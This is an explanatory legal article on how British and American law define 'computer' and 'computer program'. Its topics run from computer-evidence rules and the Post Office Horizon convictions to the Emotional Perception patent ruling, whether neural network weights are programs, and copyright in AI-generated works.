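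In May 2026 the government said in the King's Speech that it would include the reform in a National Security Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*, the government plans court orders to control cyber criminals' behaviour and new powers to search people suspected of hiding evidence. It also promised to "unlock the power" of security professionals, which campaigners took as a commitment to a defence. None of the announced measures concerned the meaning of "computer". A defence would still require some difficult drafting, because Parliament would have to specify which people or activities it protects. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 wants it to allow for automated scanning and testing by AI agents, which the drafters of the 1990 Act did not have in mind.

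### When the word itself triggered a burden

Parliament had defined "computer" much earlier, in the law of evidence. English courts traditionally excluded hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. This was awkward for businesses, whose records often contained information from employees who could not be traced or would not remember it. Section 5 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968 allowed computer records as evidence in civil cases on certain conditions, including that the business had regularly used the computer for that kind of information and that the computer had been working properly. The Act defined a computer as "any device for storing and processing information".

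These conditions suited a large machine in a company's accounts department, with operators who could vouch for it, but the definition was not limited to such machines. In 1995 Parliament abolished the general rule against hearsay in civil cases. Computer records no longer needed a special rule to be admitted as evidence, so Parliament also repealed section 5.

In criminal courts, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred anyone from using a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact without showing that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document's production or accuracy. A witness could tell the court what a mechanical gauge had shown, but if the gauge contained a computer, the prosecution also had to satisfy section 69. As manufacturers put chips into ordinary instruments, a rule for unusual evidence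 came to apply to much police work.

The House of Lords case *DPP v McKeown* (1997) shows what could follow. Sharon McKeown took a breath test at Widnes police station shortly after midnight in July 1992. Both samples read 78, against a legal limit of 35. The sergeant's watch showed 00:13, but the machine's clock showed 23:00. The machine did not adjust for British Summer Time, which accounted for an hour of the difference, but nobody could explain the other thirteen minutes. Nobody disputed the actual time of the test, and it made no difference to the charge. A director of the machine's supplier stated that the clock's circuitry was separate from the parts that measured alcohol.

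The High Court still quashed her conviction. It also quashed that of Christopher Jones, who had refused to give a second sample on the same machine after the first registered more than four times the limit. The House of Lords restored both convictions in February 1997, almost four years after the trials. Lord Hoffmann held that a fault mattered only if it affected how the computer processed, stored or retrieved the information in question (The Independent, *Computer evidence not vitiated by faulty clock*, 1997).

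That was a sensible repair, but it did not end the arguments. In October 1997 the High Court heard *Director of Public Prosecutions v Garnett*, about a breath-testing machine that showed the wrong date. In November it heard another section 69 challenge, in LCCSA's *Roberts v Chief Constable of Gwent* (1997).

Section 69 was also a weaker safeguard than it looked. In McKeown's case a police sergeant had certified that the machine complied "to the best of his knowledge and belief", and the magistrates could accept this unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. A sergeant can check that a machine gives the right reading for a known quantity of alcohol, but he cannot examine its software. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that section 69 did nothing about the most common source of error, people entering the wrong data, and that computers were becoming too complex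 for anyone to certify. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000.

### The presumption and the Post Office

After the repeal of section 69, criminal courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The House of Lords had applied this presumption to breath tests in *Cracknell v Willis* in 1988. It had let drivers challenge a reading with evidence of how much they had drunk or of their condition when arrested, which they could give without knowing anything about the machine.

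In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu Services. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran it of theft or false accounting. More than 900 people had been convicted by 2015, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Under the presumption that computers work properly, subpostmasters had to produce some sign of a fault before anyone had to prove that Horizon worked, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

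The Post Office's conduct, as well as the presumption, contributed to the wrongful convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, because Fujitsu employees gave evidence that Horizon was reliable, and courts might well have accepted a certificate from one of them. But the prosecution would have had to address Horizon's reliability in every contested case that relied on its figures, and the defence would have had a particular person's assurance to challenge.

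Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, without changing the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The Ministry did not want to bring back a rule for all computer output, and suggested concentrating on evidence that software generates rather than routine material such as text messages and photographs. Drafters would then have to define the difference, although modern phones use software to combine several exposures into one photograph.

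## What counts as a computer program

Lawmakers needed a term for the machine in hacking laws, and in intellectual property law they also needed one for the instructions it follows. Programs were hard to classify because people write them as text but use them as part of a machine. American copyright law came to protect them as texts, while the European patent treaty lists them as things that are not inventions. A company therefore usually wants its product to count as a program in a copyright case but not in a patent application.

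### The American copyright definition

In 1974 the US Congress set up the National Commission on New Technology Uses of Copyrighted Works, or CONTU, to advise it on photocopiers and computers. CONTU's 1978 *Final Report* proposed a definition of "computer program" that Congress enacted word for word in December 1980. It defines a program as "a set of statements or instructions to be used directly or indirectly in a ...".

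This definition is based on what the instructions are for. It names no programming language or storage medium, and it leaves "computer" undefined. CONTU had seen storage move from plug boards to punched cards, magnetic tape and chips, and it concluded that these changes had not altered the nature of programs. The history of recorded music showed the danger of making protection depend on the medium. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the music it played, because people could not read it by eye. Until 1972, federal copyright law did almost nothing to stop people duplicating sound recordings.

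CONTU had an economic reason for protecting programs. Writing one costs far more than copying it, so few people would market a program that anybody could freely duplicate. The definition also determines what users may do. Loading a program into a computer makes a copy, so the commission proposed that anyone in rightful possession of a program could copy and adapt it as needed to run it, and keep a backup. But Congress limited this right to the "owner" of a copy, which gave software companies a reason to license their programs instead of selling them.

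All the commissioners agreed that programs deserved some legal protection, but they disagreed about whether it should be copyright. The novelist John Hersey dissented. He accepted copyright for a program written for people to read, but argued that once the program was in a form that could control a computer, it communicated with nobody. In his view, it then opened and closed circuits, making it part of the machine, and copyright had never protected machine parts. Melville Nimmer, a copyright scholar, joined the majority but shared some of Hersey's unease. He suggested that Congress might one day protect only programs whose output could itself be copyrighted, which would exclude a program that ran a building's heating.

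### Code that only a machine reads

Hersey's objection soon came before a court. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read, and then use software to translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that a chip can execute. In the early 1980s Franklin Computer sold the ACE 100, a computer designed to run software written for the Apple II. Franklin had copied 14 of Apple's programs, and one copy still contained an Apple programmer's name. Franklin did not deny the copying but argued that copyright did not cover these programs, and a trial judge had enough doubt to refuse Apple a preliminary injunction.

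In *Apple Computer v. Franklin Computer* (1983), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision, relying on the words "directly or indirectly". A computer can execute only object code, so the instructions it uses "directly" must include object code. It uses source code "indirectly", after translation. The court pointed out that Congress had adopted the definition after Hersey's dissent, so the court could not read his view back into the statute.

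Some of Apple's programs were stored permanently in read-only memory chips. Franklin argued that programs stored this way were pieces of equipment. The court disagreed, because the definition does not depend on where the instructions are stored.

Franklin's better argument was that copyright could not cover operating systems, the programs that run the computer itself. American copyright does not protect a "process", a "system" or a "method of operation", and an operating system exists to operate a machine. The judges replied that Apple was claiming its particular instructions, not the method they carried out, and that the definition did not distinguish programs that do a user's work from programs that manage the computer. They told the trial court to decide whether Franklin could have written a different program to do the same job. If it could not, protecting Apple's code would in practice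 have protected the method too.

The European Community did not define "computer program". Its 1991 software directive required member states to protect programs as literary works, and the preamble included programs "in any form", even those built into hardware. The directive therefore covers programs on chips, as the American court had held under US law. The European Commission had explained in its proposal that any definition would become obsolete as programs changed, though the 1980 definition has not. British prosecutors later gave a similar reason for the lack of a definition of "computer".

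### Whether weights are a program

Neural networks are harder to classify. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed mathematical function to the total. During training, software compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then usually stop adjusting the weights and store them in a file. To use the network, somebody runs ordinary software that loads the file and does the arithmetic. That software is plainly a program, but the file of weights may not be.

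The American definition first requires "statements or instructions". CONTU described programs as consisting of "words, phrases, numbers, and other symbols", so a file of numbers can qualify. But it also assumed that a person could read, understand and follow the instructions. With enough time, a person could do a neural network's sums by hand, but would probably not understand what most of the weights were for. Object code is also very hard to read, and *Apple v. Franklin* still protected it. However, each piece of object code makes the chip do something definite, such as add two numbers or move to another step. A weight of 0.37 is a quantity that other code multiplies, so it looks more like a figure in a spreadsheet.

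One argument for treating a neural network's weights as a program is that changing them changes what the machine does. The same network, run by the same software, may recognise faces with one set of weights and tumours with another. On this view, the weights contain most of what a programmer would once have written as explicit rules. But the argument would also make a tax table a program, because changing the table changes what payroll software does, and few people would call it one.

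The requirement that a program be "used directly or indirectly in a computer" is easier for a weights file to meet. A chip cannot execute a weights file on its own, but "indirectly" covers source code, which a chip cannot execute either. A court could still read "indirectly" to cover only instructions that software translates, not numbers that software looks up.

The instructions must also bring about "a certain result". Weights meet this part of the definition easily if "certain" means only that the instructions have some definite effect on the computer. A language model can answer almost any question and may answer the same question differently each time, but an operating system also has no single result, and a program that shuffles cards is meant to be unpredictable.

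So most of the doubt is about the first phrase. A developer could reduce that doubt by treating the weights and the code that runs them as one program, but a court might then protect only the code that the developer's engineers wrote.

US copyright also requires a human author, whether or not the work is a program. Engineers choose a network's design, training data and training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, and nobody decides what any one of them should be. A court could accept that weights are a program and still find that they have no author. It could also decide that weights are not a program but protect them as some other kind of work, if it thought the engineers' choices had shaped them enough. American law has not settled whether weights are a program or whether they have an author.

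Whether copyright protects model weights matters to companies that publish them under licences with conditions. Without copyright, those conditions would bind only people who had agreed to them. CONTU's economic reasoning partly supports protection, because training a large network is expensive and copying the file is cheap. But the commission also said that copyright should give no more economic power than is needed to encourage creation, and developers have spent heavily on training without knowing whether copyright protects the result.

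The EU's Court of Justice considered a related question in *Sony v Datel* (2024). Datel sold software that let people cheat at a racing game on Sony's PlayStation Portable, for example by removing limits on a speed boost. The software changed values that the game kept in the console's memory while running, but did not change the game's code. The court held that the software directive did not protect those values, because they did not enable anyone to reproduce the program. A developer could argue that a neural network's weights are different, since they stay fixed while the network runs and nobody can reproduce the trained network without them.

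### Programs "as such"

In European patent law, the word "program" has caused much less trouble than the phrase "as such", which qualifies it. Under the European Patent Convention, signed in 1973, the European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents for Britain and the other member countries. Article 52 allows patents for "inventions" in all fields of technology but says that some things are not inventions, including mathematical methods, ways of doing business and "programs for computers". It excludes these things only to the extent that a patent relates to them "as such". Britain's Patents Act 1977 has the same effect. Neither text defines a computer or a program.

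If the exclusion covered everything that depends on software, nobody could patent a car's anti-lock brakes, but if it covered only a program on its own, a patent lawyer could avoid it by mentioning a computer. Nearly everyone wanted a rule in between, but the words "as such" do not define one. In 2005 the European Parliament voted 648 to 14 to reject a directive that would have set a common rule for the European Union.

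English judges meanwhile developed their own rule. They asked whether an invention made a technical contribution to what people already knew, and did not count a contribution that consisted only of excluded matter, however new or clever it was. In *Aerotel v Telco* (2006), the Court of Appeal turned this into four steps:

1. Work out what the patent claim covers.
2. Identify what the inventor has actually added to human knowledge.
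3. Ask whether that addition falls solely within the excluded matter.
4. Check that it is technical.

The court heard two cases together. Aerotel had patented a system for prepaid telephone calls that used a new kind of exchange, so its contribution was more than a program or a way of doing business. Neal Macrossan had applied to patent an automated way of producing the documents needed to form a company. His contribution was a program that ran on ordinary computers and did the work of a solicitor or company formation agent, and the court refused his application.

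The EPO had been moving towards what lawyers call the "any hardware" approach, under which a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any physical equipment, even a pencil and paper. The program matters later, when the examiner asks whether the invention was obvious, because at that stage the EPO ignores features that contribute nothing technical.

The Court of Appeal thought this plainly wrong. Taken literally, it would treat a new story printed in a book, or a new song on a CD player, as an invention. The court called it "not intellectually honest" to pretend at the later stage that the story was already known. A month later, in *Duns*, an EPO appeal board replied that the English approach was not a good-faith reading of the treaty. It argued that English judges had confused whether something is an invention, which depends on what kind of thing it is, with the separate requirement that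 it add to existing knowledge.

In 2021 the EPO's highest tribunal, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, sided with *Duns* in a case about simulating how pedestrians move, but British examiners went on applying *Aerotel*.

### A network that recommends music

The conflict reached the UK Supreme Court through a company called Emotional Perception AI, which wanted to patent a way of recommending music and other files. Its system starts with pairs of tracks that people have described in words, such as "happy" or "relaxing". Software turns the descriptions into points in a mathematical space, so that tracks with similar descriptions lie close together. It also measures physical properties such as tempo, volume and rhythm, and uses them to place the tracks in a second space. Training then adjusts a neural network until the distances between tracks in the second space match those in the first as closely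 as possible. The trained network can then analyse the sound of a track nobody has described and find others likely to produce a similar feeling.

In 2022 a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) refused the application, finding that it was for a computer program as such. The company appealed, arguing that a neural network has no program. It pointed out that an engineer can build a network as a box of electronic components, with no central processor to follow a list of commands. The company said that a network running on an ordinary computer merely imitates such a box, so it has no program either.

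The government's lawyers conceded in the High Court that a neural network built in hardware had no program. In November 2023 the judge, Sir Anthony Mann, found that the same must be true of a software emulation of one, since its behaviour came from training and not from code a person had given it. The patent office changed its practice at once. *UKIPO embracing AI* (2023), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, quotes the office's new instruction that examiners "should not object" to inventions involving neural networks on the ground that they are computer programs.

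Eight months later, in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The government had changed its argument to say that the weights were the program, and Lord Justice Birss accepted this. He defined a computer as "a machine which processes information" and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. A different set of weights makes the machine process information differently, so he thought that the weights were instructions. He also found no technical contribution, because the quality of a recommendation depended on how the listener would feel about it. The office rewrote its guidance again, and the patent firm Keltie noted that the exclusion now had a relatively broad reading.

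### Why a neural network is a program

On 11 February 2026, five judges of the UK Supreme Court unanimously decided the final appeal in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*. Lords Briggs and Leggatt first considered what a computer is. They thought Birss's definition too broad, because a basic oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox all process information. They said a computer differs from these devices because people use it to perform computations. This definition is nearly circular, and although it excludes the jukebox, it still covers a good deal of household equipment. The judges quoted with approval a passage from Birss that treats the chip in a washing machine as a computer with a program, so Harry Cohen's example from the 1990 hacking debate would count.

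The company wanted the meaning limited to digital computers with a central processor. The judges refused to tie the treaty to "a particular technology which happens currently to be prevalent". Engineers used analogue computers before digital ones, and are now developing quantum computers, which process information in a fundamentally different way. The judges presumed that the treaty's concepts were meant to accommodate technological change, especially because the treaty concerns patents. Three years earlier, in the *News Corp* case about digital newspapers, Lord Leggatt had written that he saw no reason to presume that a statute covers new inventions. The two positions are compatible if the presumption comes from patent law's purpose of dealing with new things.

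A broader meaning of "computer" required a broader meaning of "program". The company relied on *Gale*, a 1991 case in which a judge had described a program as a series of instructions that a central processor can follow. The Supreme Court answered that the judge had been describing the only kind of computer relevant to that case. It treated a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow "to produce desired manipulations of data".

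The judges then rejected the idea, accepted by both lower courts, that a neural network is a machine. Engineers can run the same network on an ordinary computer, on reconfigurable chips or on hardware built for it, and get the same outputs. So the network must be abstract, and the machine that runs it is the computer. The whole network is the program, including its weights, the arrangement of its neurons and the mathematical function each one applies, because together these determine what the machine does with its data.

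The company's other distinctions between a neural network and a program did not persuade the court. Neurons work in parallel rather than following a sequence of "if X, then Y" rules, but ordinary programs often run in parallel too. Permanently wiring the weights into a circuit makes no difference, because a program stored in a read-only chip is still a program, as courts had held in *Gale* and, for copyright, in *Apple v. Franklin*. It also makes no difference that training set the weights. Programmers have long used programs to write other programs, such as compilers that turn source code into machine code, and the court saw no reason to treat instructions differently because a computer had produced them.

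The best opposing argument came from two interveners, the patent attorneys' institute CIPA and the IP Federation, who said that weights are data used by the running software and are not instructions to the computer. The court largely avoided deciding where data ends and instructions begin by treating the whole network as the program. But it also agreed with Birss's reasons for calling the weights instructions, so the ruling gives some support to a developer who claims that a file of weights is a program. A court deciding a copyright case would not have to follow the ruling. Since the judges thought it irrelevant whether a person or a computer had written the instructions, their reasoning does not help to show that weights have a human author.

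### Why the claim was still not excluded

The company won the appeal even though it lost the argument about programs. The Supreme Court kept only the first of the four *Aerotel* steps, working out what the claim covers, and abandoned the other three, although nobody had challenged the steps in the lower courts. British courts are not bound by the EPO's tribunals, but they normally follow the Enlarged Board unless convinced that it has gone wrong. The Supreme Court also thought there was real merit in the criticism that *Aerotel* confused what an invention is with what it adds.

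Under the "any hardware" approach, it was easy to conclude that the claims were not for a program "as such". The network needed some kind of computer to run on, and the claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device.

The government had called this test "window dressing", because any competent patent lawyer can put some hardware into a claim. The judges replied that the words "as such" justified a low hurdle, and that the government had offered no other reading of the treaty's text. The criticism still fairly describes what happens in practice. The UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), a notice of 14 July, told examiners to object to a claim as not being an invention only if it involves no technical means at all, and hardly any application from a software company will fail that test.

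The exclusion has therefore moved to a later stage, which the Enlarged Board calls the "intermediate step". An examiner divides the claim into its features and asks whether each one contributes to the technical character of the invention as a whole, not whether it is technical by itself. Only features that contribute can help show an inventive step, meaning that the invention was not obvious to a skilled person. The examiner disregards hardware that does nothing technical in the invention, but a rule that would be excluded on its own can count if it works with the hardware to solve a technical problem.

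This means the result now depends on "technical", a word the treaty does not define, rather than on "as such". The UK Supreme Court declined to develop the test or apply it to the music system, because nobody in Britain had used the test before and the lower tribunals had not considered it. The court let the patent office and the courts choose any appropriate way to identify an invention's technical character. The office told examiners that they may consult the EPO's guidelines but need not follow them. Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules* points out that it is unclear how examiners will decide, since there is little British case law on the subject.

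It is also unclear how much examiners may consider earlier inventions at this stage. The Enlarged Board described the step as a filter "in view of the closest prior art", but the Supreme Court said that whether the technical character looks new or inventive matters only afterwards. The patent firm D Young & Co advises applicants to show how the features that distinguish their invention provide technical character, if necessary by interacting with other features.

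### What the patent office has done since

An early decision on a different invention shows how much the result can depend on who applies the test. FLIR Belgium, a maker of marine sensors, had applied to patent an on-screen dial for boats that shows a reading, such as the wind angle, and only the part of the scale near it. When the reading passes a threshold, the display moves to another part of the dial, and a short delay stops it from flickering between the two parts.

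The examiner filtered out nearly all the dial's features as mere presentation of information. A hearing officer then restored most of them, as Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026) explains. The displayed segment depended on real sensor data, and preventing flicker reduced distraction for the person steering, which the officer considered a technical purpose. The officer removed only three features, including a smooth panning movement that was just "visually appealing". Lewis Silkin takes the decision as evidence that the new test can produce materially different results from *Aerotel*. It may, but the officer sent the question of inventive step back to the examiner, so FLIR did not yet have a patent.

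Emotional Perception has done worse. GJE's *Emotional Perception* reports that on 28 May 2026 an examiner again found against the company, this time because its claims lacked an inventive step. A hearing followed on 4 August. The hearing officer had refused the patent by early October, according to World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026). He insisted that his reasoning was consistent with the Supreme Court's, and the company's lawyer accused the office of "archaic thinking".

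## Works generated by a computer without a human author

Copyright in a program does not automatically cover what the program produces. A novelist who writes on a word processor owns the novel, and the software company has no claim to it. It is harder to say who owns a weather map that a computer draws from satellite readings, or a picture that software makes from a one-line request, because nobody composed either. The British Parliament gave such works an owner in two provisions of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The US Congress enacted no special rule, and a US appeals court has since held that a work whose only author is a machine cannot have copyright.

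Section 178 of the British Act classes a work as computer-generated if it is "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work. This copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year of creation, as Authors Alliance's *The UK’s Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025) explains, whereas an ordinary author's copyright runs until 70 years after death. The deemed author also lacks an ordinary author's moral rights, such as the right to a credit.

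The Act does not define "computer". The bill originally said "generated by a computer", but Hansard (1988) records Lord Young of Graffham, the trade and industry secretary, asking the Lords to accept the removal of "a" because it should not matter whether people used one computer or several. (Authors Alliance quotes the definition with the "a" still in it.) New machines have since caused few problems for the definition. The main difficulty has been that the Act requires such a work to be "original" but does not define that word.

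### Who made the arrangements for one picture

Suppose a woman asks an image generator for a fox asleep on a library shelf, drawn like a Japanese woodcut, and keeps the first picture it produces. The Act protects graphic works "irrespective of artistic quality", so the picture's quality does not matter. A court would first have to decide whether she is the author in the ordinary sense. If she had sketched the composition for the software to follow, or reworked the picture afterwards, it might show enough of her own creative choices, and section 9(3) would not apply. But she supplied one line of text, and the software determined the fox's pose, the colours and the lines, so a court could well find that the picture has no human author.

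The user and the developer could each claim to have made the necessary arrangements. The user decided to make a picture and chose what it would show. The developer gathered the training images, trained the model and runs the servers. The picture would not exist without both of them, so the word "necessary" does not settle which of them is the author. The words "the work" give the user a better argument, because the arrangements must be for the creation of this picture, and the developer prepared only to make pictures in general. The British government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) states that the author of what a general-purpose AI produces will usually be the person who entered the prompt.

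No court has decided the point, and the wording could support other answers. The wording resembles a phrase in the Copyright Act 1956, which gave the copyright in a film to the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for making it. That person is usually a producer, who organises the work and may never operate a camera. By analogy, if a publisher pays for a system that writes its own prompts and illustrates a thousand articles, the publisher has a good claim to the pictures, even though nobody there described what they should show.

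The woman's copyright would still last longer if she were an ordinary author. If she made the picture in 2026 and is only its deemed author, her copyright lasts until the end of 2076. If she is its author in the ordinary sense and dies in 2076, it lasts until the end of 2146. Anyone with a plausible claim to human authorship will therefore make that claim first and rely on section 9(3) only if it fails.

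### How the clause got into the Act

Official studies had given Parliament little reason to legislate. Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, traces the question of authorship through the Whitford Committee's 1977 report, a 1981 government green paper and a 1986 white paper. The white paper named three possible authors: the writer of the program, the source of the data and the person running the computer. It found that the lack of a special rule had caused "no practical problems". It recommended that courts go on asking who had supplied the essential skill and labour, and that there be no copyright if nobody had.

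In *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), a judge showed that the ordinary rules of authorship could be applied to work produced with a computer. A newspaper group ran a prize competition in which readers compared letters on a card with grids of letters printed in the paper. A programmer had used a computer to produce the grids. Another newspaper reprinted them and argued that they had no copyright because a computer had made them. Mr Justice Whitford, who had chaired the 1977 committee, thought this as unrealistic as saying that a pen is the author of what somebody writes with it, and he held that the programmer was the author.

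That reasoning works well when a person has planned the output through the program, as the competition's programmer had. Businesses worried about output that nobody had planned so closely. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), an archival study, shows that lobbyists thought the 1956 Act protected computer output too weakly unless a human author directly controlled its conception and execution. They asked for a right like the one in sound recordings and films. A recording doesn't have to be original to get copyright, so a tape of birdsong qualifies. Parliament adopted a film-like test for choosing the owner, but applied it to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which must be original.

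Introducing the bill in the Lords on 12 November 1987, Lord Young called it the first copyright law anywhere that tried "to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence". He wanted people to invest in AI systems with confidence. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the government was also thinking of statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists.

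Later that month the Lords debated whether to define "original". Lord Williams of Elvel, for the opposition, complained that Parliament was telling judges to decide what its own statute meant. Lord Lloyd of Hampstead replied that courts had managed well enough since 1911, and had even accepted railway timetables as original. Lord Beaverbrook, for the government, also opposed a definition. In Hansard (1987) he said that an original work was one its author had created independently, with enough "skill, knowledge, creative labour, taste or judgment" to deserve protection. Three months later he said that the deemed author of a computer-generated work would have no moral rights because this person would not have made any personal, creative effort.

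Those two explanations are hard to reconcile. If a work needs some creative effort to be original, and the person who gets the copyright made none, it is unclear where the originality comes from. The problem was easy to overlook when the standard of originality was low enough for timetables to qualify.

### Countries with similar clauses

The British clause is unusual, but several other countries have a similar one. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* is wrong to say that no other country's copyright law contains such a provision. Goold also calls the clause "unique", although he cites New Zealand's Copyright Act of 1994 and Ireland's of 2000, which copied it. South Africa added a similar clause in 1992 and Hong Kong in 1997. India's 1994 version is worded differently and makes the author "the person who causes the work to be created", which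 fits the woman who asked for the fox better than it fits the developer.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore as having similar clauses, but leaves out Ireland and South Africa. Including Singapore appears to be a mistake, because its Copyright Act 2021 has no equivalent clause and its Court of Appeal held in 2011 that a literary work needs a human author. The department's statement that courts abroad have hardly tested these clauses either is better supported.

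### A pool game and its player

The main British case on section 9(3), *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd* (2006), came 18 years after Parliament passed the section. Nova made Pocket Money, a coin-operated pool game with cash prizes, and sued the makers of two rival games. Pocket Money's program built each frame on the screen by laying stored pictures of the balls and cue over a picture of the table. In the High Court, Mr Justice Kitchin had to decide who was the author of those frames.

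Kitchin held that either David Jones, the Nova director who designed the game, or Jones's program had created the frames. If the program had, section 9(3) still made Jones the author, because he had devised the look of the game's parts and the rules for combining them, and had written the program. The player also affected each frame by turning a knob to aim the cue and pressing a button to set the power of the shot. But Kitchin found that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and made none of the necessary arrangements.

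Nova lost on infringement, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2007 because copyright does not protect the general ideas behind a game (reported in Out-Law News). So the case is weak authority on section 9(3). Kitchin did not need to decide whether the frames had a human author, since Jones was their author either way.

An AI developer might still use the case to argue that someone who types a prompt is like the player. The comparison is weak because Jones had made the pictures and provided for every position the player could reach, while nobody at the developer drew a fox or decided where one should sleep.

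The same features explain why so few people have relied on the clause. When one person writes a program and runs it, ordinary authorship and section 9(3) lead to the same owner, and ordinary authorship gives more protection. When the developer and the user are different people, they often have little to dispute. OpenAI, for example, told the British government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs".

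### When "original" changed its meaning

In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Infopaq* that copyright under EU law covers a work only if it is "its author's own intellectual creation". Later rulings required authors to make free and creative choices that stamp a work with their personal touch. A work does not qualify if rules or technical constraints leave no room for such choices. Britain was then an EU member, so its courts had to apply this test when reading "original" in the 1988 Act, and could no longer treat hard work alone as enough.

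The Court of Appeal's *THJ v Sheridan* (2023) applied this test to pictures made by software. Andrew Mitchell had written a program that displayed market data on options (rights to buy or sell an asset at a set price) as tables and graphs. His business partner Daniel Sheridan, a trading mentor, showed some of the charts in online presentations after Sheridan's licence ended. Mitchell's side claimed that the charts were his intellectual creation and that section 9(3) made him their author. Sheridan's side answered that the charts were not original and that, if they were, their author under section 9(3) was the user, who chose which option to display and over what period.

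The trial judge found for Mitchell on copyright because he had put enough skill and labour into the display. Lord Justice Arnold held that this was the old test and that the European one was more demanding, but found that Mitchell passed it. Mitchell had taken components from a software library, but he had chosen the layout, fonts and colours, and the other side had offered no evidence that technical constraints had dictated those choices. Because the display showed little creativity, its protection was narrow, and only a close copy would infringe.

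By the appeal, the two sides agreed that if the charts were original, Mitchell was their author, so Arnold did not have to interpret section 9(3). But the way Mitchell's side had pleaded the case shows the difficulty, because if the charts were his own intellectual creation, they had a human author and were not computer-generated.

Goold presents this as a dilemma. An original work needs a human author, and a computer-generated work has none. If section 9(3) applies only to original works, it covers nothing. If it is an exception to the originality rule, it protects works that would otherwise be free for everyone to use, which needs explaining. Other rights without an originality test usually have some other condition. A database maker, for instance, must show a substantial investment, but section 9(3) has no comparable condition. Goold reads too much into *Nova* when he finds support there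 for the view that "arrangements" simply means original contribution. Kitchin first said that the player had contributed no artistic skill, and then, as a further point, that he had not made the arrangements either.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admits that section 9(3) seems to contradict itself. It doubts that a court would say the provision can never apply, because Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect, but it cannot say what an original work without a human author would be. A court could ask whether the fox would count as original if a person had drawn it. That test would allow the provision to apply, but it would mean abandoning the European idea that originality is a relationship between a work and its maker.

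### The American choice

CONTU, the American commission whose definition of "computer program" Congress adopted, concluded in 1978 that works people make with computers deserved protection if they were original works of authorship under the existing Act, and that "no amendment is needed". The commission thought of a computer as a tool like a camera or a typewriter, which does only what somebody directs it to do. Whitford took much the same view of the pen. CONTU's conclusion settled the cases in which a person was in control, but the others still depended on the meaning of "author", which Congress had not defined.

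The US Copyright Office interprets "author" to mean a human being. In a January 2025 report, it found existing law adequate for generative AI. It concluded that, with the tools then generally available, a prompt alone does not give the user enough control to be the author of the result. A user who generated a picture with only a prompt would therefore have no copyright in it. If they put the picture in a children's book, they could protect the text they wrote and their arrangement of text and pictures. If they altered the picture creatively, they could protect their alterations. The Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material on this basis.

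Some Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright for people who write prompts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, in which a man shared an image he had made with a generative tool and another person reposted it. The court found infringement because the man's prompts had determined some of the image's details.

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* tested the American rule directly. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, a trial judge agreed in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. The appeals court reasoned that other parts of the Copyright Act make little sense if the author is a machine.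 Copyright belongs first to the author, so an author must be able to own property. The usual term depends on the author's life, and the Act also provides for the author's surviving spouse and children and for signatures on transfers.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system. The court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it properly before the Copyright Office. *Thaler* therefore does not decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author, which is what most users of image generators would want to know. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, but that does not mean it endorsed the appeals court's reasoning.

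In 1988 the British drafters had already dealt with nearly all of the practical objections that the appeals court later raised. They gave the copyright to a person or company and fixed the term at 50 years, so it didn't depend on anyone's lifetime. Thaler, as the person who made the arrangements, is close to the claimant they had in mind. In Britain he could have claimed copyright without calling his machine an author, but he would have had to persuade a court that the picture was original.

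### The proposal to remove the clause

The British government consulted on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025. It said it would prefer to remove the protection for computer-generated works unless the responses showed that the protection was beneficial. It published its conclusions on 18 March 2026. Fewer than half of the 11,520 responses dealt with these works. Among people who answered in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection in its current form. On a separate question, 87 per cent thought the law could be clearer.

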